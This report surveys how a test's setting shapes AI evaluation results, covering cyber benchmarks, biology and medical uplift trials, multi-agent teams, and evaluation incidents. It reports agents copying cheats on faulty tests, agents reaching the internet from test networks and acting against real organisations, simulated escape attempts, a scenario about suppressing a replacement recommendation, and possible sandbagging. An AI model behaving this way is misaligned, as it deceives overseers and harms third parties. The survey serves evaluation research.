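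Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June 2026, in response to sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated. It found a real jump in the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unsure whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice, because spending on the search rose sharply under Glasswing, and more searching would have turned up more flaws even with an older model.

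Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair objection to treating a benchmark score as a forecast of disaster, but it does not show that the models lack the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, published by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre in June 2026, describes how the British government tried the defensive use in weekly hackathons, where teams used leading models to search the government's public code for unknown vulnerabilities. The teams built their own tools and kept what worked. The centre did this because a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model will help people find and fix real flaws. AISI learned something similar from its cloud exercise. Models asked simply to read the source code produced the most reports of serious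 flaws, but many were overstated or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers spent so long sorting the reports that this seemingly easy method took the most human time. The supply of people who can check and repair flaws may therefore limit a programme like Glasswing more than the model does.

Both leading American AI companies now give defenders different access from everyone else. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to approved security organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and government partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5, passes cybersecurity requests to a different model, Opus 4.8. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave vetted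 defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, after many had found that ordinary models kept refusing their requests.

How long this head start lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. In July AISI estimated that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps in capability that quickly. Once an open model does reproduce them, no company will be able to withdraw it, and organisations that have not installed the repairs will face the attack that Glasswing was meant to prevent.

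## People, laboratories and other AI agents as part of the environment

A model's environment includes the skills and equipment of the people who use it and any other AI agents working beside it, as well as its potential target. Either the users or the other agents can change a result as much as the AI defenders did on the cyber ranges.

### Planning an experiment and carrying it out

In an uplift study, researchers usually assign volunteers at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

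AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 2025 result of this kind, in which people without a scientific background had to write a protocol (step-by-step instructions) for a virology experiment. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a leading model as for those using the internet. The confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably consistent with the data, was 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the increase in the success rate depends on the rate without the model. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% with the model.

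*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of similar size on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Novices gained much less from language models when they had to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025, without teaching them the techniques. The participants worked on five tasks that together modelled a virology project, and the main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

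The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't show whether the models reduced the chance of success or doubled it, but it is evidence against a fourfold gain, roughly what novices achieved on paper.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% and 27%.

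The secondary results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. A pooled analysis of the tasks, added after the trial, estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

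The models in the trial already had extensive knowledge of biology. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer, and in one of the core tasks the models often gave incorrect details. People who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but requested the right ones no more often than the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a careful technique looks like.

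AISI is more positive about laboratory work. It reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for this. The correlation may also arise because persistent people both ask more questions and succeed more often. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants who used the model more did no better at cell culture.

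A trial with today's models might give different results, because the participants used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools trained specially for biology make fewer of the errors that held people back. Users also become more practised, and software may connect models directly to laboratory equipment. Better models should help more with problems caused by wrong answers than with difficulty handling the equipment. Success was also easier in the trial than it would be outside, because the participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and the companies' safety filters were off.

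### What the user already has

The danger a model adds can range from almost none to a lot, depending on who uses it. CSIS illustrates this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group, and its height represents how difficult that is, not how bad the harm would be. The rungs are the expertise, money, equipment, materials and staff the person or group already has. A model adds some rungs, but others may still be missing.

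A novice starts with little of the training or equipment a dangerous project needs, so even a good explanation leaves most of the work to be done. An expert may already have the training and a laboratory. In a study published in August 2026, for example, researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. As CSIS notes, this took experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is little evidence of what a novice could do. A state may start with even more. A model can't supply enriched uranium or the machines that produce it, but it might help a government that already has a civilian nuclear industry solve technical problems faster.

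Whether an added capability makes a dangerous project achievable depends on what the user already has. Suppose that a project needs knowledge, practical skill, equipment and materials, and that a model supplies only knowledge. A novice who lacks all four still can't do it, and a state laboratory that already had all four only saves time. The model adds the most danger when the user is a technician who lacked only knowledge, because the technician can now complete the project.

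The laboratory trial therefore can't show how much models help trained biologists. Novices are still worth testing because there are so many of them that even a tiny rise in each one's chance of success could matter. But a company that tested only novices could miss the group its model helps most.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can also lose much of its usefulness between its own answer and the user's decision. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which somebody falls ill at home, and four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each one. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had a chatbot running on one of three models, while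 a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models (1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

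The conversations show where the correct answers were lost.

| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when it works alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because people left out necessary facts, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The second drop occurred because people did not pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of those were correct. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency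 care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary benchmarks did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while its users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with AI models acting as patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results.

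All three models in the experiment are now old. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five newer ones on judging how urgently a patient needed care. The models scored 6.4 percentage points higher when the questions read like a patient's messages than when they followed an exam format. This is further evidence that a test's format affects scores, but no human users took part.

Two other studies did involve people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors became more accurate with a model's help but also trusted it when it was wrong. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either a basic chatbot or one designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the specialized versions as more comprehensive, so the software around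 a model can improve the conversation. Neither study measured whether laypeople could identify their own condition, so it is unclear how much of the gap newer models have closed.

### A team with nobody responsible for safety

Other AI agents can also change what an agent does. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same software jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All nine ran on the same model as the single agent.

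One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of those 28 to catch 95%. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to compromise on safety or cost.

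Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 but only 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the four other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A tester could not have predicted the result on one job from how a model behaved alone, or even from how its teams behaved on the other job.

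Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders at an accident each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Across the five models, the gap averaged 24 points, but only 4 after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. The adjustment alone is weak evidence about causes, because the researchers did not control which teams ran tests. But they also changed how some teams worked. Teams were as safe as single agents when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program and the manager provided a written safety specification. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably achieve this.

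The explanation fits the news job less well, and all five models came from Anthropic. "Less safe" also has a limited meaning here, because the teams were pursuing savings as instructed.

### Agents that work for different people

Agents may also serve users who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios in which several people shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a coordinator, a single agent acting for everybody, with a team in which each person had a separate agent.

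In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than their overnight budget could cover. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and a team without messaging achieved 7%. Larger teams did less. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took some action, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Another AI model judged whether there was consent, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

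Agents sometimes did worse when they could message each other directly. In the clinic scenarios, where agents tried to book urgent appointments on a full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Teams without direct messages could still read shared patient notes.

In a third set of scenarios, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the request beforehand, but the message had reached its working context only 47% to 67% of the time. When a software check blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without the check.

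Most of these are coordination failures, and few would be dangerous by themselves. The comparison also changes more than the number of agents, because a coordinator receives every user's request directly. Still, Paliskara and colleagues show that a group can do badly even when each agent can handle its own user's request.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up misconduct from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. Agents could report the fault, accept the failure, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

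Of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record contained a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

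In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a line in the team's instructions telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Agents working alone with that line cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68.

Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before the system had accepted a cheat.

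Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Over three rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% without warnings, but ended at 12% with them. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating was more persistent within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem, 70% cheated on the next one too, compared with 32% of those that had begun with an empty record.

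### How twelve features of a setting affect behaviour

The cheating experiments varied a few features of one kind of task. In April 2026, AISI researchers took a broader approach in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). They built 11 settings in which a model could do something its users would not want. In one, an assistant that chose messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. They varied 12 features randomly and independently, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models.

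Six of the features were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals. They included a threat to replace the model and the prospect that a human would review its actions. The other six included the date and whether the instructions encouraged the model to act independently. The statistical analysis treats each feature as multiplying the odds of misbehaviour:

odds = e^(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

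Here *b* sets the starting level for a given model and setting, and each *c* is the effect of one feature. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving the model a goal and implying that the humans' aims conflicted with its own each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. Either change would raise a 2% rate of misbehaviour to about 3%, and a 50% rate to 60%.

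Strategic and non-strategic features had about equal influence overall. Explicitly telling models not to do things humans would disapprove of had one of the largest effects. More capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts over goals, though models varied a lot. These results don't fit the view that models are single-minded schemers or the view that their misbehaviour is just random error.

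The experiments don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The first versions of the settings produced almost no misbehaviour, so the researchers changed them until it appeared. If they had made those changes only in scenarios with a threat, for example, they could have created the effect they wanted to measure. They reduced this risk by trying each change on random combinations of features and models. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the line between strategic and non-strategic features is a matter of judgement.

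### What a system can achieve and what it tends to do

An environment can change how often a model attempts a harmful act, or how often its attempts succeed. Let t(M, E) be the chance that model M attempts the act in environment E, and r(M, E) the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance that the model does the harm is then t × r.

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts a forbidden shortcut in 1% of its tasks and succeeds in half of its attempts, so it does harm in 0.5% of tasks. Better security that halves its success rate lowers this to 0.25%. But if the agent joins a team where the shortcut is normal and attempts it in 40% of tasks, it does harm in 20% of tasks under the original security. A capability test that orders the agent to take the shortcut would miss this change, because the success rate would be 50% both before and after the agent joined the team.

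One way to separate the two effects is to tell the system clearly what to do and change nothing else. In the clinic scenarios, clearer instructions alone raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The agents already had the tools they needed, so much of the original shortfall came from how they tended to act. House rules helped the personal assistants less, since an agent can't act on a message that hasn't reached it. The novices in the laboratory were already trying to succeed, so they were limited mainly by what they could do.

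Some settings change both what an agent knows how to do and what it thinks is allowed. A teammate's cheat, for example, shows an agent how to pass the faulty test and suggests that cheating is acceptable. Vaid partly separated these effects. Showing single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. In another experiment, all the agents saw identical cheat code, and adding a line stating that an audit had reversed its acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Because only that line differed, the drop came from the change in apparent permission. The remaining high rate suggests that having a ready-made method, or simply seeing a teammate use it, also matters.

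The distinction between a model's skill and its tendencies matters less when a criminal is directing the model, because the criminal supplies the intention. The main questions are then whether the model refuses and whether the attack works. An unsupervised agent may attempt something nobody asked for, so its tendencies matter as much as its skill.

A ranking of models by their tendencies may not hold in another setting. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 resisted cheating better than any OpenAI model. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The results don't directly conflict, because the Claude versions differ, but neither is a safe basis for calling one company's models more honest in general.

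## The case for testing a model apart from its planned use

A model can end up in environments its developer never planned for, and some of these reachable environments may be far more dangerous than the planned one. Testing a model in its planned setting seems sensible, since results depend so much on the setting. A company that sells a customer-service assistant, for example, would test it with the tools, permissions and filters that its customers will get, but those results may not hold in other environments.

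### Attackers choose their targets

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of breaking into each of 95 hospitals and an 80% chance of breaking into each of five others that run old software. The average is about 5%, which applies to an attacker who picks a hospital at random. An attacker who first finds one of the weak hospitals and then targets it succeeds 80% of the time. A developer that tested the agent only on a typical hospital's network would have reported 1%.

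Someone attacking computers over the internet can scan thousands of networks and attack only those with an opening, even if few have one. Fighter pilots in 1940 had less choice of target. Dowding thought a bomber's fuel tanks were too small to be the only thing pilots aimed at, and as a result many bullets hit parts that would not burn.

Attackers also respond to defences, so it is misleading to multiply risk factors as if they were independent. Security planners have used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, where threat is the chance of an attack. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argued that methods based on this formula can misdirect spending on protection. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) gives one reason. An intelligent adversary looks for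 targets where vulnerability and consequences are high, so the chance of an attack on each target changes as defenders strengthen them.

Suppose an attacker will attack one of two hospitals and would succeed 40% of the time at either. One hospital then improves its defences, which cuts the success rate there to 10%. If the attacker still chose at random, the chance of success would fall from 40% to 25%. If the attacker switches to the other hospital, the chance stays at 40%.

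Some attackers who use AI switch targets. The Amazon Web Services report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker who relied on commercial AI services and "simply moved on to softer targets" after meeting strong defences.

This argument assumes that attackers can easily find weak targets and care little which one they attack. Both premises are plausible for a criminal who wants money from anyone. A spy who wants the files of one ministry can't switch to an easier target, so that ministry's defences matter more than those of the weakest office in the country. Even for the criminal, the environment matters, because testers have to know what targets exist before they can find the weakest. The argument therefore counts against testing on an average or planned target, but it does not justify leaving the target out of the evaluation.

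### Models that nobody can confine

A general-purpose model sold as a coding assistant also reaches students, accountants and criminals. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch how people use it and block some of them. It loses most of that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because other organisations can then run and modify the model themselves (Scientific American, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once the weights have spread.

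The Chinese company Moonshot took this into account with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 with a plan to publish the weights by 4 November. It removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the exercises in which the model learned by trial and error, but tried to keep the model's general coding skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

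| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still much better at this kind of attack than its predecessor. General coding skill may account for much of the remaining improvement, since anyone who can write and debug complex software can also learn a good deal about breaking it.

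Moonshot could make this decision without knowing who would download the model or what they would attack. It compared two versions on the same test and released the weaker one. But the value of the cuts depends partly on context, because attackers can also use other models. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On this test, an attacker could already do slightly better with DeepSeek's model than with the released Kimi. Without the cuts, Kimi would have scored about five percentage points higher than DeepSeek's model.

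The 81% may also understate what attackers can get from the model, because they can train it further on the kind of material Moonshot removed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that publishing the weights puts attackers in much the same position as testers. Testers who want to know what attackers will be able to get from the model should therefore try retraining it before its release.

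Training a model to refuse harmful requests would have been a poor substitute for the cuts. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. Even if the safeguards had worked, someone with the weights could have tried to train the refusals away.

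Keeping a model closed makes tests in its planned environment more informative, but only about that model. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that the gap is somewhat longer on simulated networks that require long attacks. A test with a closed model's filters on may correctly show that its customers can't use a dangerous capability. If a test with the filters off finds that capability, it still gives early warning of what an open model may soon let anyone do.

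Moonshot argues that open weights also help defenders, because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That is a reason to publish a model even if it has some dangerous skills. But defenders and attackers would use the same files, so the benefit to defenders doesn't justify testing only the defensive uses.

### Results that go out of date

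A test result for a planned environment applies only while that environment stays roughly the same. An office assistant that could only read a calendar when its developer tested it may later gain the ability to send emails, and then to make payments. Each addition is small and useful, and the person who approves it may never have seen the original test.

New supporting software, or scaffolding, can have the same effect. Barnett and Thiergart cite tests from 2024 in which GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, had to exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker overwrite part of a computer's memory. In the original test it exploited 5% of them. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

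Repeat testing can work where somebody controls the system and knows about each change, as in a government department or a bank. CSIS recommends that agencies buying advanced AI systems require recurring evaluations, incident reports, records that auditors can inspect, and a fresh assessment whenever performance changes materially. Repeat testing works less well for a downloaded model, because its users have no duty to tell the developer that they have given it new tools.

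Retesting is also necessary when the model improves, even if its surroundings stay the same. An open internet connection that was harmless with a weak agent may be dangerous with a stronger one. AISI accepted the risk of such a connection for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider it for newer models.

### Testers' mistakes about their own test networks

In 2026, three organisations with long experience testing AI models discovered that they had misjudged the environments where they ran cyber evaluations.

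| Tester | What it assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The test network was highly isolated, and models could use the network only to install software packages | The package software had an unknown flaw, through which models could reach the internet and Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic | The models had no internet access | A misconfiguration had left internet access open |
| AISI | Agents would use the internet access it gave them to download tools | The same access let them act against real people and organisations |

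OpenAI (2026) had taken precautions, but they depended on software with a flaw that nobody had yet found.

Anthropic made a simpler mistake, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the builder of the test environments. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six of the runs. Each incident had led to unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the access.

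Spot checks would probably have missed the problem. Reviewers who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking any of the six. Even the full review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of records that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic disclosed it in a later assessment. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe.

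AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI knew the connection was open but did not anticipate this use of it. It was also wrong about the exercise itself, whose faulty instructions led the agent in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed.

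Any claim that a model is safe because of where it will operate depends on facts about the surroundings, and experts got those facts wrong even for fairly small networks built for testing. A hospital or power company has a larger and older network, which outsiders understand less well. The British made a similar mistake when they confidently believed that a layer of inert gas surrounded the hydrogen in Zeppelins.

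A new model first runs on its developer's own computers, where it may operate for months without the filters that customers get. A test of the public product would not cover that period. Anthropic and OpenAI could reply that the incidents happened with their usual safeguards off. Anthropic reports that the filters on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, so a test under planned public conditions might have correctly found little danger.

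A safeguard's effectiveness can also vary from one incident to another. Anthropic used the records of the first three incidents to check another safeguard, a filter that reviews an agent's proposed actions one by one. The filter would have blocked 66% of the actions in one incident, 55% in another and only 7% in the third, so a description of the planned environment could not have included a single reliable figure for it.

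The incidents show that a safety case should not rest on the environment alone when the model could do serious harm if the description of that environment were wrong. The environment still matters, since a better understanding of it would have prevented the incidents. AISI is introducing finer control over network access, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Anthropic has also added live monitoring.

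### Flattering settings and expensive ones

A developer that chooses its own test setting can choose one that makes its model look safe. The developer usually gains from releasing the model, and outsiders may not know which other settings it tried.

Chance alone can produce a flattering result if a developer tries enough settings. Suppose a model's true success rate at an attack is 30% in each of eight settings, and the developer makes ten attempts in each. The chance of seeing no more than one success is about 15% in any one setting, but about 73% in at least one of the eight. A developer that reported only its best result could then truthfully report a success rate of 10% or less.

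A developer can also choose badly without meaning to mislead anyone. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach it to respect limits, for example by accepting failure when a task was impossible. In tests before release, the version without these exercises behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

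The company later tried scenarios designed to bring out a fault it had seen in the incidents, a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8. The original tests had not included these conditions, where the difference mattered most, and Anthropic now thinks leaving the extra exercises out was probably a mistake.

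Using a standard benchmark would reduce the developer's freedom to make flattering choices but not remove it, because a company can still choose the benchmark, the harness and the number of attempts. A different harness raised GPT-6.2 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores by about 30 percentage points. A better remedy is for an independent tester to fix the settings in advance and publish every result. CSIS recommends independent evaluators and enough disclosure about methods and limitations for others to audit a test. Independent testing would protect both benchmarks and realistic tests, so the risk of flattering choices is a stronger argument for independence than for either kind of test.

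A more direct argument for simple tests is that they take less work. Five sets of tools, four kinds of user, six targets and three levels of defence make 360 combinations, and ten attempts at each would take 3,600 runs. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 20 hours each, the programme would take 72,000 hours of running time. Computers can do many runs at once, but somebody has to build the settings and check that the results make sense.

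Release schedules may not leave enough time for a long trial. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which gave the British and American testers about 11 days between the two. An eight-week trial like the one with laboratory novices would have ended in September, long after the weights were due to be published.

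Still, nobody has to test every combination. Cheap tests can identify models with little relevant skill, and testers can save expensive ones for the settings where a mistake would do the most harm. CSIS wants the US Congress to pay for secure cyber ranges and controlled biological facilities, which would spread the cost of building them over many models. Testers can reasonably start with a benchmark to save money, but they shouldn't treat its score as a forecast of what the model would do in a hospital.

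### A benchmark is also a setting

People who favour testing in stated environments reply to all these arguments that every test has an environment. A hacking benchmark, for example, has particular targets, tools and time limits, but leaves out the staff, alarms and customers of a real organisation. Barnett and Thiergart explain that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, we can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set. Real tasks do not come from that set, so the score doesn't automatically apply to them.

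This reply is correct, and it rules out the common reading of a score as a property of the model alone. Every experiment measures s(M, E) for some environment E, rather than s(M), even when the people reporting it forget to describe the environment.

A tester can choose an E that makes harm as easy as possible instead of the planned environment, as OpenAI did when it ran its evaluation without the usual filters to estimate "maximal" cyber capabilities. If the model fails there, it should also fail in settings where harm is harder. Its success rate in the permissive setting should therefore be an upper bound on its success rate in those settings.

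Sparks illustrate the logic. At its most easily ignited mixture with air, hydrogen takes about a tenth as much energy to ignite as petrol vapour. An engineer who finds that a spark is too weak to light that mixture doesn't need to test it on petrol vapour. If the spark does light the hydrogen, the engineer needs another test to find out whether it would also light petrol vapour.

Let E* be the permissive test setting for an AI model M, and let s(M, E) be the model's score in environment E. The score in E* is an upper bound if s(M, E) ≤ s(M, E*) for every environment E the model could reach. A score near zero in E* then rules out frequent success in any of those environments, and testers don't need to know which ones the model will end up in. If the inequality holds, testing in E* is the best way to handle models moving to new environments, tools changing, and assessors misjudging where a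 model will be used.

### When the upper bound fails

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on capabilities, because testers cannot be sure they have got the best out of a model. The jump from 5% to 71% with new scaffolding supports this argument. Their conclusion is less severe for misuse, where testers need only get more out of the model than any likely attacker could. Testers may manage this against amateurs if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. A hostile state with many experts is harder to outdo, and publishing or losing the weights removes much of the testers' advantage.

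A model acting for itself is harder to test, because it may use skills that no human tester knows how to bring out. It may also underperform on purpose. Training it on examples of the dangerous task can sometimes make it show what it can do, but as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can supply examples of an attack that humans have not yet thought of.

Adding options to a setting also doesn't always make it easier. The agents in the clinic experiment, for example, did worse when they could message each other directly. A tester who assumed that messaging could only help would have tested only with it and put the upper bound too low. It is safer to try several permissive settings and use the highest result.

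A small number of attempts can also give false reassurance. If ten out of ten attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 31%, and after a hundred straight failures it could still be as high as about 4%. Even a 1% success rate is useful to an attacker who can freely try thousands of times.

The upper bound works worst for propensities, because there is no general scale from restrictive to permissive. Anthropic built simulations based partly on the 2026 incidents, and the table gives the share of runs in which its models crossed a line.

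| Simulation | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise with no permitted solution: a severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Ordinary technical task that the model could not complete inside its test environment: an attempt to get out | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified copy of the Hugging Face case: an attack on Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

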